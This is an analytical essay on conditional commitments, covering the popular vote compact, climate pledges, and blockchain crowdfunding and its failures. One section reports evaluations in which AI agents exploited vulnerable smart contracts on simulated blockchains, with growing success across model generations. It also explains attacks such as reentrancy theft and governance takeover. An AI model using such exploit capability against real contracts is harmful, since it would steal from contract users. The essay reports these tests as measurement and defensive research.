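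Democrats run all 18 member states (Associated Press, *Democrats have gained control in more states*, 2026). With few exceptions, states joined when Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature (Bauer, *A “Political Earthquake”?*, 2026). The elections of 2000 and 2016 largely explain this, since in each a Democrat won the national vote but lost the presidency.

Republican voters are less opposed to a national popular vote than Republican politicians are. *A plan to sidestep the Electoral College may fail in court* (Saksa, 2026) reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive group, in which 47% of Republicans preferred the popular vote and 45% the Electoral College. Republican-controlled chambers have also passed the compact, including Oklahoma's Senate in 2014 and Arizona's House in 2016, but neither state joined.

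Conditional offers work on people who want the same result but won't act alone. People who dislike the result still have no reason to join. Republican leaders who expect their party to lose the presidency under a national vote object to the compact taking effect at all, so it doesn't help that nothing would happen until enough states had joined. They may be wrong about which party would benefit. The America First Policy Institute's *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026) points out that Trump won the national vote in 2024 but lost every state that is now a member, so the compact, had it been in effect, would have made all of them appoint his electors. But as long as most politicians think they know who would gain, a condition on how many states join won't change their minds.

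States that oppose the compact can't protect themselves by staying out, because states with just over half the electoral votes can change how the whole country elects its president. The compact can therefore leave some parties worse off than before, unlike the equilibria of the conditional contribution mechanism. Vikram Amar, a law professor prominent in the popular vote movement, thinks adopting it without Republican states would be a mistake. He told Gooding (2026), in *Blue tsunami may have outsized 2028 impact as left eyes Electoral College*, that the compact can't have the credibility it needs if people see it as partisan.

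### The last 48 votes

In November 2026, Democrats won full control of five states that have not joined. Together these states could raise the total to 283.

| State | Electoral votes | Record on the compact | Governor or governor-elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | Legislative hearing in 2025 | Supports a national popular vote |
| Michigan | 15 | House passed it in 2008; Democrats did not enact it when they controlled the state in 2023–24 | Did not respond to the Associated Press |
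| Arizona | 11 | House passed it in 2016 | Declined to say |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Neither chamber has passed it | Supports the idea |
| Nevada | 6 | Both chambers passed it in 2019; governor vetoed it | Did not respond to the Associated Press |

The compact could reach the required 270 electoral votes if one of Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada stayed out, but not if two did. Without Michigan, the other four states would bring it to 268, and without Pennsylvania to 264. If Pennsylvania and Wisconsin joined, adding Arizona and Nevada would leave the total 2 short, although the Associated Press wrote that any two of the other three states would be enough. New Hampshire, which the campaign also considers promising, has 4 votes and could replace Michigan but not Pennsylvania.

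All five are also swing states, which candidates court because either party could win them. A national vote would take away that advantage. In 2019, Nevada's Democratic governor, Steve Sisolak, vetoed the compact because he thought it would reduce the influence of small states like his. Democrats tried again in 2023 with a constitutional amendment, which both chambers passed. But its sponsor didn't seek the further approval it needed to reach the ballot in 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Bill Analysis the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*.

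If other states reached 270 electoral votes without Nevada's, Nevada would lose its special influence whether or not it had joined. Refusing helps Nevada only if its refusal stops the compact from taking effect. A state in its position therefore has a reason to block the agreement but little reason to wait for others to bring it into force, so its refusal differs from ordinary free riding.

The compact needs 270 electoral votes by July 20, 2028, to govern that year's election. Vikram Amar calls talk of using it in 2028 "nonsensical", because setting it up without major glitches would take much longer than a year or so.

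### Leaving before and after July 20

Members can withdraw from the compact, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next term begins. This period runs from July 20 to January 20 and covers the campaign, the election and the meeting of the electors. Kickstarter's limit on last-day cancellations is a weaker version of this rule.

Member states can leave the compact before July 20. Even if all five new states joined, it would have only 13 votes to spare, so California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Michigan or New Jersey could each suspend it by withdrawing. A legislature that disliked the spring polls could in principle do this, but it would have to move quickly, because repealing a law takes time and new laws often don't take effect immediately.

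After July 20, members depend on each other to obey the compact. In 2004, Bush won about 3 million more votes than Kerry nationwide. But if 59,393 of Bush's voters in Ohio had switched to Kerry, Kerry would have won the state and the presidency, by 272 electoral votes to 266. With the compact in force, Democratic officials in the member states would have had to appoint Republican electors and make Bush president, even though Kerry would have won under the old rule. The compact changes the winner only when the national popular vote and the old rule favor different candidates, and that is also when members have the strongest reason to break it.

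National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* argues that a state can't leave during the compact's six-month blackout on withdrawal, because a compact is a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The argument is reasonable, but somebody would have to win it in court in the roughly six weeks between the election and the meeting of the electors. Olson (2026), in *The “Compact” To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*, asks who would have standing to sue and whether courts could resolve all the issues before Inauguration Day.

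The National Popular Vote compact's condition is met when states with at least 270 electoral votes between them have the compact in effect as law, whatever their officials intend to do. A state that is certain to break its promise still counts towards the 270. Tennenholtz's model doesn't have this problem, because the computer runs the same program that it has read.

### Consent and counting

Opponents may defeat the compact before any state can break it. The Constitution bars states from making agreements or compacts with each other without the consent of Congress. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues that this makes the compact unconstitutional unless Congress approves it. Olson adds that Congress would probably have to consent by passing a law, which the president could veto.

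The campaign replies that the Constitution leaves the appointment of electors entirely to the states, so the compact takes no power from the federal government and needs no congressional consent. It adds that no court has ever struck down an interstate agreement for lack of consent. That record is only modest reassurance, because few interstate agreements have tried to change how the country elects its president. National Popular Vote says that opponents plan to sue once enough states have joined, and it has been seeking support in Congress as a precaution. States must therefore decide whether to join without knowing if the compact is valid.

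The compact also relies on vote totals from states that haven't joined it. Members must treat another state's official count as conclusive if that state finalizes it by the federal deadline. Ronald Rivest and Philip Stark have argued that nobody could then challenge an absurd total, even a billion votes for one candidate. Koza (2025), in *Call for Correction of False Statements*, calls this claim demonstrably false. Olson points out that problems can arise even when counts are honest, because members can't force a non-member to take part in a national recount, and because ranked-choice voting, which is counted in several rounds, leaves unclear which round's figures to use.

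Akhil Amar, a Yale law professor who has a strong claim to originating the idea behind the compact, now worries that its lack of clear rules for settling disputes could lead to a constitutional crisis. I think the doubts about enforcement and disputed counts are more serious than the one about consent, because Congress or the courts could settle that before an election, but nobody will know whether a state obeys an unwelcome result until one happens.

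### Climate pledges with vaguer conditions

Conditional climate pledges often lack the clear numerical threshold that the compact has. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) examined 168 of these plans in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*. Most developing countries had made at least part of their plan conditional on outside support, such as money, technology or training, but they often didn't define the conditions well. Carrying out all the conditional parts would also have cost more than the $100 billion a year that richer countries had promised in climate finance.

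Those conditions mostly concern help from richer countries. The European Union's pledge before the 2009 Copenhagen summit was closer to the promises in the five-player game. The EU promised to cut its emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and to 30% below if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. It never adopted the 30% target. The offer didn't define "comparable" or "adequately" precisely, and no independent body had the authority to rule that others had done enough.

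A vague conditional pledge is safer for the government that makes it, since it can always say that others fell short, but it is also less useful. A country considering deeper cuts can't tell how much more it must do to trigger the EU's extra 10 percentage points, or whether the EU would agree that it had done enough. Heitzig and Oechssler's mechanisms could combine such pledges, but only if governments first stated them as measurable amounts.

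MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft instead want countries to negotiate over a single number, a common carbon price. Each country would promise to charge emitters at least that price per tonne of carbon dioxide, through taxes, tradable permits or a mixture, as long as the others did too. A government that argues for a higher price is therefore also offering to charge it. Their lowest-pledge rule is a simple model of this. Because a single government could defeat such an agreement, they suggest that a supermajority could set the price for a coalition of willing countries.

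That would make the treaty more like the compact. But states with 270 electors can decide a presidential election for everyone, whereas countries responsible for half the world's emissions can eliminate at most half of them. The coalition would therefore still need to attract reluctant countries, and MacKay and colleagues propose paying poorer ones to take part. A common price is also hard to check, because a government could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a tonne and cut its existing fuel taxes by the same amount. The treaty would have to specify which taxes count and who inspects them.

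## Crowdfunding by smart contract: Bitcoin, ConstitutionDAO and Gitcoin

A state can pass the popular vote compact and still break it, because officials have to carry it out. With a smart contract, computers carry out the promise instead, at least when it concerns money they already control.

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. Each owner has a private key, a secret number that produces digital signatures anyone can check. To pay somebody, the owner signs a transaction and sends it to the network. Every computer applies the same rules and rejects any transaction that breaks them. A smart contract adds conditions to those rules, such as "pay these coins to Ann if she asks before June, and otherwise let Bob take them back". The network then rejects any payment that violates the conditions, even if the person who wrote them has signed it.

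### Pledges that only work together

Bitcoin allows a kind of assurance contract in which nobody holds the backers' money. A Bitcoin wallet contains separate coins of various sizes rather than a single balance. A transaction uses up whole coins as inputs and creates new ones as outputs. A signature normally covers the entire transaction, so any change invalidates the signature. But signers can choose to cover only their own coin and the outputs, which lets other people add coins later (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026, *TwoStepDemocracy*).

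Mike Hearn, a programmer who left Google to work on Bitcoin, turned this into a method of crowdfunding. Hearn (2011), in *Protocol changes*, already used Kickstarter to explain the purpose of such contracts, and Hearn's guide, *Contract*, sets out the steps. Suppose an organizer wants 10 bitcoins and five people pledge 2 each. Each backer signs a transaction that takes in their own 2 bitcoins and pays 10 to the organizer, then sends it to the organizer's server. The organizer can't cash a single pledge, because the network rejects any transaction that pays out more than it takes in. Once all five pledges arrive, the server merges them into one transaction that takes in 10 bitcoins and pays out 10, which the network accepts. In practice, slightly more has to come in to cover a processing fee. If only four people pledge, no money moves, so no refunds are needed.

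If four backers have pledged 8 bitcoins toward a goal of 10, the organizer can't collect the 8 alone, but can add the missing 2 and get those 2 straight back by collecting the full 10. The organizer pays only the processing fee, so this is even cheaper than doing the same on Kickstarter.

Backers can also withdraw a pledge before the campaign succeeds, because the pledged coin stays in their wallet until then and spending it on something else cancels the pledge. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) describes a stricter contract, in which backers can get their money back only if the campaign misses its target by a set date. To its authors' knowledge, Bitcoin can't express this contract without the extension they propose.

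Small pledges are relatively expensive to process. Each pledge adds an input to the final transaction, and Verlaan and Pouwelse found that the fee rises linearly with the number of inputs. Collecting $1,500 from 150 people who give $10 each therefore costs more than ten times as much as collecting it from ten people who give $150 each.

### Lighthouse and Flipstarter

Hearn built this design into a program called Lighthouse, which was meant to let crowds fund work such as Bitcoin's development. Brave New Coin's *Lighthouse Tackles Decentralized Crowdfunding* reports that Olivier Janssens, a wealthy Bitcoin investor, gave him $40,000 towards it. Janssens wanted a new way to pay Bitcoin's main developers, and his donation paid for much of the program.

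Lighthouse opened to the public in January 2015 with one project, an appeal for 3.5 bitcoins for the health charity Medic Mobile, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin-Powered Crowdfunding App Lighthouse Has Launched*. The appeal reached its target within 24 hours, but 3.5 bitcoins were worth only about $750 at the time. BitSquare, a project to build a currency exchange, raised nearly half of its target, so under the all-or-nothing rule it received nothing. Hearn stopped working on Bitcoin in January 2016, and Lighthouse never became an established platform.

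The design had more success on Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin in 2017. Its users raise money with a similar tool called Flipstarter. A tally on the website *Flipstarters on Bitcoin Cash* includes 134 funded projects, which received a total of 15,545.84 BCH (the currency's unit), an average of 116 BCH each. It leaves out failed campaigns, so it doesn't show the success rate.

Some campaigns failed. Bitcoin Cash Node and Bitcoin ABC, two teams that wrote competing versions of the currency's software, both used Flipstarter. Bitcoin Cash Node reached its goal of 978 BCH, with 38% of the money coming from one backer, but Bitcoin ABC's campaign expired before reaching its goal. The list of pledges to Bitcoin Cash Node also shows backers adding their own promises. One offered to raise their pledge by 1 BCH for every new contributor, and another person gave 1.70 BCH in response.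 This matching pledge rested on the backer's word, because a signed pledge is for a fixed amount.

Flipstarter is awkward to use compared with Kickstarter, whose backers need only a card. Flipstarter organizers have to rent a server, and donors need a particular wallet with a plug-in, according to *DonationCash*, in which the FEX team announces a rival product.

### Deposits held by a program

Ethereum, a later blockchain, runs general-purpose programs that can hold money themselves. A crowdfunding contract on Ethereum needs a target, a deadline and a list of who has paid what. It accepts deposits until the deadline. After that, the organizer can withdraw the whole sum if deposits have reached the target; otherwise, each backer can withdraw their deposit. Anyone can read the code before paying, and nobody can change the rules afterwards unless the code allows it.

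These pledges are more binding than Flipstarter's because backers can't spend the money elsewhere while the contract holds it. But a contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so backers of a failed campaign have to claim their refunds and pay to do so. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) explains that users pay a fee, called gas, for every operation they ask Ethereum to perform. It estimates that one formula for a refund bonus uses 21 units of gas per contributor, while another, which involves logarithms, uses at least 407. The price of a unit rises when many people want to use the network.

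### ConstitutionDAO

In November 2021, a group of strangers calling themselves ConstitutionDAO tried to buy an early printing of the US Constitution at a Sotheby's auction. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that pools money on a blockchain and usually makes decisions by voting with digital tokens. ConstitutionDAO raised about $47 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from 17,437 wallets, according to Haig's report, *ConstitutionDAO Irks Donors as Gas Fees and Transaction Costs Eat Into Refunds*. The median contribution was $206.26.

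ConstitutionDAO promised refunds if somebody outbid it, so contributions were conditional on winning the auction. Rival bidders, not the organizers, would determine how much money that took. They could also see roughly how much the group could afford, because contributions on a blockchain are public.

*Constitutiondao shutting down lost auction refunds* (2021) reports that Ken Griffin, a hedge fund billionaire, bought the document for $43 million. The group had raised more than that, but its organizers said a higher bid would have left too little money to look after the document.

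A program can't bid at Sotheby's or check who won, so people had to control the money. Before the auction, Fortune (2021) reported the group's warning that its "trusted signers" might lose the keys to its wallet or steal the funds. They did neither, but after the auction the organizers spent several days deciding what to do before they closed the project, so contributors still depended on them to honour the promise.

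Code handled the refunds. According to ConstitutionDAO's closing page, contributors were entitled to a million tokens called PEOPLE for each ether they had given, and could exchange the tokens for ether at the same rate. A contributor who had given 0.05 ether, then worth a little over $200, could return 50,000 tokens and get 0.05 ether back.

But contributing cost about $60 in gas, and claiming a refund probably cost another $60, according to Haig. These fees didn't depend on the size of the contribution. Someone who gave the median amount and claimed a refund therefore lost about $120, or 58% of their contribution. For someone who gave $2,700, roughly the average, the fees came to 4.4%. For anyone who gave $50, claiming the refund would have cost more than the refund itself.

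Backers of a failed Kickstarter campaign pay nothing, but ConstitutionDAO's contributors faced fees both to contribute and to get refunds. Blockworks' *ConstitutionDAO Will Shut Down After Raising $49M* puts the fees for contributing at $866,918 in total, or about $50 per wallet. Market Realist's *ConstitutionDAO Bidders Lost Millions in Fees Amid Failed Bid* estimates the refund fees at $1.5 million.

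AssangeDAO used the same platform, Juicebox, three months later and won its auction. Fortune (2022) reports that the DAO raised 17,422 ether, about $53 million, from more than 10,000 people and bid 16,593 ether for a digital artwork about Julian Assange's imprisonment. The proceeds went to Assange's legal defence and a related campaign. The contributors wanted the money to go there, so a high price was no loss to them, whereas ConstitutionDAO needed to buy cheaply.

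### Matching by the number of donors

Quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favours projects with many donors, is the best-known funding rule to come out of the Ethereum community. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, with Hitzig and Weyl, proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people value.

To find what a project should receive, take the square root of each contribution, add the roots together and square the result:

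*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A sponsor pays the difference between this amount and what the donors gave. If the sponsor's fund is too small, one option is to scale all the subsidies down equally. In this example, three projects share a fund of $5,100, half of what the formula requires:

| Contributions | Total given | Subsidy by the formula | Subsidy from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
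| 4 people give $25 each | $100 | $300 | $150 |
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $9,900 | $4,950 |

When everyone gives the same amount, the project's funding grows with the square of the number of donors, as it does on Snowdrift. But here a sponsor pays for most of the growth, so donors don't owe more when others join.

Buterin and colleagues prove that self-interested people provide the efficient amount of funding under this rule if the sponsor's money is unlimited. Suppose 100 people value a project equally and give equal amounts. The formula multiplies a small extra gift from any of them by 100, so each keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to them. That dollar is then worth one dollar to the group, which is what it costs. The proof also assumes that value rises smoothly with funding. For threshold goods such as a bridge, Buterin and colleagues suggest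 adding an assurance contract.

### Fake donors and friendly ones

The formula depends on counting people, which makes fake identities profitable. Buterin and colleagues illustrate this with a scheme that pays a tenth of the quadratic amount plus nine tenths of what donors gave. A fraudster poses as 20 people and gives $1 under each name to a project that pays into the fraudster's own bank account. They calculate that the $20 comes back as $40, and that a fraudster would need at least ten identities to break even. But this leaves out the nine tenths of donations that the scheme also pays. The full formula returns $58, and even two identities would make a small profit, turning $2 into $2.20, so identity checks are more important than their example suggests.

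Real people can also collude. In another of their examples, 100 people each put $1,000 into a worthless project and share the $1 million it receives. Anyone who secretly gave nothing would be $801 better off, so the conspirators face a free-rider problem. A small group whose members can watch each other is harder to stop. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers project owners who back each other in repeated rounds. If two owners each split $100 equally between their own project and the other's, the formula gives each project $200, twice what it would get if each owner funded only their own.

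Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula also overfunds projects when honest donors care about each other's benefits as well as their own. If the sponsor's fund is limited, the extra money comes at the expense of other projects. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but that person has many friends who donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project receives nearly the whole fund.

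### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted quadratic funding soon after Buterin and colleagues proposed it. Companies and foundations supply the matching money, usually $50,000 to $200,000 per round. Staff or volunteers vet the projects, and most rounds cap the share one project can receive.

Gitcoin introduced Passport to limit fake accounts by scoring donors on evidence that they are real people. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes users submitting social media accounts and paying some tokens, and points out that real people who pass these checks can still collude.

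Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds, and six said that the original formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. Several called it a popularity contest. One explained that donors don't have time to read every project description and tend to pick names they remember, so projects with good marketing do well.

Miller and colleagues therefore designed a version that counts agreement between groups instead of between individuals. Gitcoin treats the donors to each project as a group, so people who support the same projects count as similar. A project earns a subsidy only when it attracts money from people in different groups. If 100 people give $1 each, the subsidy before scaling depends on how they are divided:

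| Groups the 100 donors belong to | Subsidy before scaling |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $0 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| 100 groups of 1 | $9,900 |

Someone who creates 100 accounts and uses them all in the same way now gains very little. Between late 2023 and 2025, 32 of 38 rounds used this version or a blend of it with the original, and distributed about $4 million. The rule's own designers interviewed eight round managers, and all eight thought it distributed money better. That is weak evidence, but the managers were free to keep the old formula and mostly chose not to.

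The new rule has drawbacks. People who independently reach the same good judgement about several projects look like a group, so their support counts for less. Half of the managers also worried that the rule discouraged participation. Under the old formula, donors liked hearing that a dollar might bring in $100.

Owocki (2026), in *Gitcoin Grants Rounds GG20-GG24*, reports that Gitcoin's last five numbered rounds, which began in April 2024, distributed more than $8 million, though later rounds used other methods as well. According to Gitcoin, the final round, in October 2025, included two quadratic rounds with $300,000 in matching money, which attracted $36,657 from about 1,286 donors. Donations fell from $95,278 in the previous round, but only a third as many projects took part, and donations per project rose slightly.

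Sponsors thus put in about $8 for every dollar from donors. At that ratio, donations work mainly as votes on how to spend the sponsors' money, as Buterin and colleagues expected for projects with broad support. Quadratic funding at Gitcoin has therefore done more to show sponsors what people want than to get many people to pay for public goods.

Giveth, the platform that ran the October rounds, combined several safeguards. It required a minimum Passport score, matched only gifts above $1 and used the group-based rule. Its staff also searched the data for fake donors, but removing those they found made no practical difference to the results because the group-based rule had already reduced the fake donors' influence. A separate round used encrypted voting to guard against collusion.

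Gitcoin is now ending the programme. It closed its grants software in May 2025 because the unit behind it cost more than it earned. In early 2026, Mathilda DV.eth's proposal, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, warned that continuing as a general grants programme could mean "a drift toward irrelevance". MathildaDV's budget report, *Gitcoin DAO* (2026), confirmed that smaller monthly campaigns on technology for defence and resilience would replace the general programme. Under the proposal, selected projects would be paid by milestone and have to report their results, and partners would contribute at least as much as Gitcoin. One commenter read the draft plan as offering about $150,000 in matching, with running costs of more than $1 million a year.

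### What the code replaces

The clearest gain from a smart contract is that backers don't have to trust their money to a company such as Kickstarter, which could in principle refuse to pay a creator, close or go bankrupt. The Bitcoin Cash Podcast's *What is Flipstarter and why is it exciting?* adds that nobody can take down a Flipstarter campaign, and contrasts this with GoFundMe's decision to withhold money raised for protesting truckers in Canada. This matters a great deal for causes that platforms or banks won't serve, but much less for a board game, since backers already get their money back reliably when a Kickstarter campaign misses its goal. A smart contract also avoids Kickstarter's 5% fee, but ConstitutionDAO's small donors paid far more than that in gas fees.

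A smart contract doesn't make people want a project or help them hear about it. Quadratic funding also requires counting people, which a smart contract makes harder because anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like.

The code also cannot verify that a funded project has been delivered. Hearn's solution is an oracle, a server that signs a transaction after an outside event has happened. An oracle could release a creator's final payment once the games arrive, but backers would have to trust whoever runs it. Requiring most of several oracles to agree makes cheating harder, provided they are independent.

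Verlaan and Pouwelse's prototype avoids the delivery problem by having a developer submit finished software and name a price before anyone pledges. Users then vote on whether to accept the software and separately pledge bitcoins to pay for it, using Hearn's method. Backers no longer risk paying for work that never appears, but the developer risks working for nothing. If the software is already public when the pledging starts, people can also free ride on it. The prototype works technically, but Verlaan and Pouwelse haven't yet tested whether a real community would vote and pay this way.

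## How smart-contract commitments fail or are turned against others

A smart contract follows its code even when the code is wrong. Within a year of Ethereum's launch, someone exploited a flaw in a crowdfunded investment fund's code and took about a third of the fund's money.

### The DAO

The fund, called The DAO, began selling tokens in April 2016. It had no managers. Members paid in ether and were to vote on which ventures to finance. They put in about 11.5 million ether, which was then worth more than $150 million and made up nearly a seventh of the total supply.

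When members withdrew their share, the code sent the ether before reducing their balance. But the recipient could be another program, which could respond to the payment by requesting a second one before the balance had changed. Somebody entitled to 10 ether could therefore collect 10 repeatedly. Programmers had publicly described this kind of flaw by June 9, and by June 14 they had proposed fixes, which the members still had to approve. On June 17, an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

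Some people argued that the attacker had broken no rules, since the code allowed every payment. Others wanted the money back, and they had some time because The DAO's code held the withdrawn ether in a separate account for 28 days. In *DAO Wars*, a post on Ethereum's official blog, Szilágyi (2016) conceded that writing smart contracts took much more effort than the developers had expected.

The developers proposed to rewrite the ledger. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke 2016) said that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide this, so a community vote would determine whether a leading version of Ethereum's software made the change by default. On July 20, the network moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether. This included ether that volunteers had taken out of The DAO to keep it safe from further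 attacks. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin 2016) called the transfer an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, had adopted it.

The rest kept the old ledger, on which the attacker's withdrawal still stands. That version, Ethereum Classic, was still running in November 2026. Six days after the split, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation was putting its resources behind the changed version.

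The DAO's developers had bound themselves to an error that they couldn't correct in time, even after other people had pointed it out. The commitment was also weaker than it looked, because it lasted only as long as most of the network was willing to apply it. Ethereum's users overruled the contract, whereas Tennenholtz's players have no way to overrule the computer that runs their programs.

Few contracts are likely to be rescued this way. The DAO held so much ether that its failure mattered to almost everyone on the network, and the 28-day delay gave the network time to recover the stolen money. If a crowdfunding contract loses $20,000, thousands of strangers are unlikely to rewrite the ledger to repay its backers.

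### Contracts that their owners can change

Many developers avoid The DAO's predicament by making their contracts upgradable. Users send money to a contract at a fixed address, which runs code stored in a second contract that the owner can replace. This lets the owner fix a flaw quickly, but also lets the owner replace a refund rule with one that pays the owner. Backers who have read the code still have to trust whoever holds the key that controls upgrades, much as they would trust Kickstarter.

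A compulsory delay before any change takes effect gives backers time to leave if they dislike the new code. It also gives attackers more time to exploit a publicly known flaw, as happened while The DAO's fixes were awaiting approval.

Some projects let members vote on changes instead, but then anyone who gathers enough votes controls the contract. In February 2022, a member of Build Finance DAO, which funded new ventures, collected enough tokens to pass a proposal letting that member issue more. The proposal failed once, then passed. The member created over a billion new tokens and sold off the group's holdings. The other members lost all control of the group, although the code had worked as written.

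### AI agents that search for flaws

Attackers have since taken much larger sums than The DAO lost. In November 2025, one stole more than $120 million from users of Balancer, an application for trading digital currencies, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues. Hackers took over $610 million from another service, Poly Network, in August 2021, but returned all of it within 15 days.

Xiao and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could carry out such thefts. They collected 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and ran the agents against copies on simulated blockchains. Together, ten AI models exploited 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. The models may have read about many of these attacks in training. The three best models still exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that were attacked after the models'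 training data ended, for up to $4.6 million.

Every contract in that test had a known flaw, so the test measured how well agents exploit flaws but not how many contracts have them. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues therefore ran two agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two flaws that they could exploit, for a total of $3,694. Running one of the agents on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Still, somebody independently exploited one of the two flaws four days later and took about $1,000.

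Newer models are much better at exploiting contracts. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after January 1, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money. Across Anthropic's models, the simulated takings had doubled about every three weeks since late 2025. This test again used only contracts that attackers had already robbed, so it doesn't show how many ordinary contracts are at risk. The figure of two in 2,849 is probably too low by now.

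In the 2025 test on recent attacks, two contracts accounted for 92% of the takings. The amount an agent could steal depended mainly on how much the contract held rather than on how complicated its code was. A popular crowdfunding contract holds the most just before its deadline. Hearn's Bitcoin design is safer in this respect because pledged coins stay in the backers' own wallets instead of in a shared fund.

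Developers can use the same agents to check their own code, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract in the 2025 test. If a contract can't be changed, they have to check it before anyone deposits money.

### Signatures that might be forged

A correct contract can still fail if somebody forges the signatures it relies on. A forger could spend a coin by signing as its owner, or rewrite an upgradable contract by signing as the contract's owner.

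Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, that they were not an immediate threat to the public, and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures rely on, so few people know what the findings mean for blockchains.

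If blockchain signatures did need replacing, the change would be harder than it is for a company. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. A blockchain's users would first have to agree on new rules, as they did after The DAO, and owners would then have to move their coins to new keys. Coins whose owners had lost their keys would stay exposed.

### Paying for an honest report

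A contract can use an oracle to check whether a parcel arrived, but the oracle may be wrong. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an escrow contract that handles an unreliable oracle by making false claims expensive.

Suppose a buyer puts $100 into the contract for a bicycle. If the buyer reports that it arrived, the seller gets the $100. To claim that it didn't, the buyer must deposit another $100. If the seller then gives up, the buyer gets everything back. Otherwise, the seller can deposit $100 and call in the oracle. Whoever the oracle rules for receives $200, and the other person gets nothing.

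If the oracle is wrong 10% of the time, a seller who sent nothing and contests the claim wins $100 with a 10% chance and loses $100 with a 90% chance. That is an average loss of $80, so giving up is better. A buyer who received the bicycle and lies about it pays $180 on average instead of $100. In general, for a price *x* and an error rate *γ*, lying costs at least

*x* × (1 − 2*γ*)

An oracle that is no more accurate than a coin toss gives no protection. Honest traders never have to call the oracle, so they avoid its fee.

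This calculation assumes that the oracle's mistakes are accidental. A creator about to collect $1 million from a crowdfunding contract could offer the oracle's operator a share of it to confirm deliveries that never happened. The contract would then execute as written and pay the creator because of the false confirmation.

### Seeing other people's pledges first

Transactions wait in a queue, usually public, until a block producer adds them to the ledger in a new block. The producer decides which transactions go in and in what order. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, explain that block producers can simulate the effect of other people's transactions and insert their own just before or after them to make a profit. They compare this to an auctioneer who reads all the bids and then adds a fake one to raise the price the winner pays.

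A refund bonus would give block producers another opportunity to profit. Suppose a campaign needs 100 ether, has 70, and will pay a 20% bonus if it fails. Just before the deadline, somebody sends a pledge of 30 that would complete it. The producer of the last block can leave that pledge out and add their own pledge of 29. The campaign then fails at 99 ether, and the producer gets the 29 back with a bonus of 5.8. Paying the bonus only on early pledges, as in Cason and colleagues' experiment, would make this trick unprofitable. Encrypting pledges until the producer has fixed their order would make the trick harder, but would also hide the running total that helps backers coordinate.

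Another defence is to make people deposit money that they lose if caught cheating. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when one opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the penalty, and cite a case in which someone exploited such a gap and caused a $20 million loss.

### The advantage of committing first

Even a perfect contract, with none of these problems, can hurt other people. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree of possible moves. A player who deploys a contract rules out some of their own later moves, and which moves are ruled out can depend on the contracts other players deploy afterwards. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player with nothing to gain can deploy an empty contract.

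Landis and Schwartzbach give a small example. Bob has a coin, which he can give to Ann or keep. Ann can then set off a disaster that ruins them both. Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin because he knows that carrying out a threat would hurt Ann too. But if Ann first deploys a contract that sets off the disaster unless she receives the coin, Bob hands it over. The disaster never happens, and Ann gains the coin because she can no longer back down from her threat.

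Going first is also an advantage in the five-player pot, even without a threat. Suppose the players must give all 10 points or none, and deploy their contracts one after another. The first player's contract commits them to keep their points whatever the others do. The second player's contract then commits them to give only if the remaining three do. Each of those three gets 24 points if they all join and at most 22 by refusing, so they join. The first player ends with 34 points and the others with 24 each, whereas Tennenholtz's identical programs would have given all five players 30. The four still do better than the 10 points they would have had without contracts, but the first player gets to free ride on them by deploying first.

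### Extortion by offering a reward

A threat doesn't have to involve destroying anything. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, show that a binding offer to pay somebody can work as extortion. In their example, a supplier chooses how much of an unhealthy product to make, and a buyer chooses how much to consume. There are four possible results:

| Production | Consumption | Supplier ends with | Buyer ends with |
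|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | €4 | €14 |
| Low | High | €9 | €13 |
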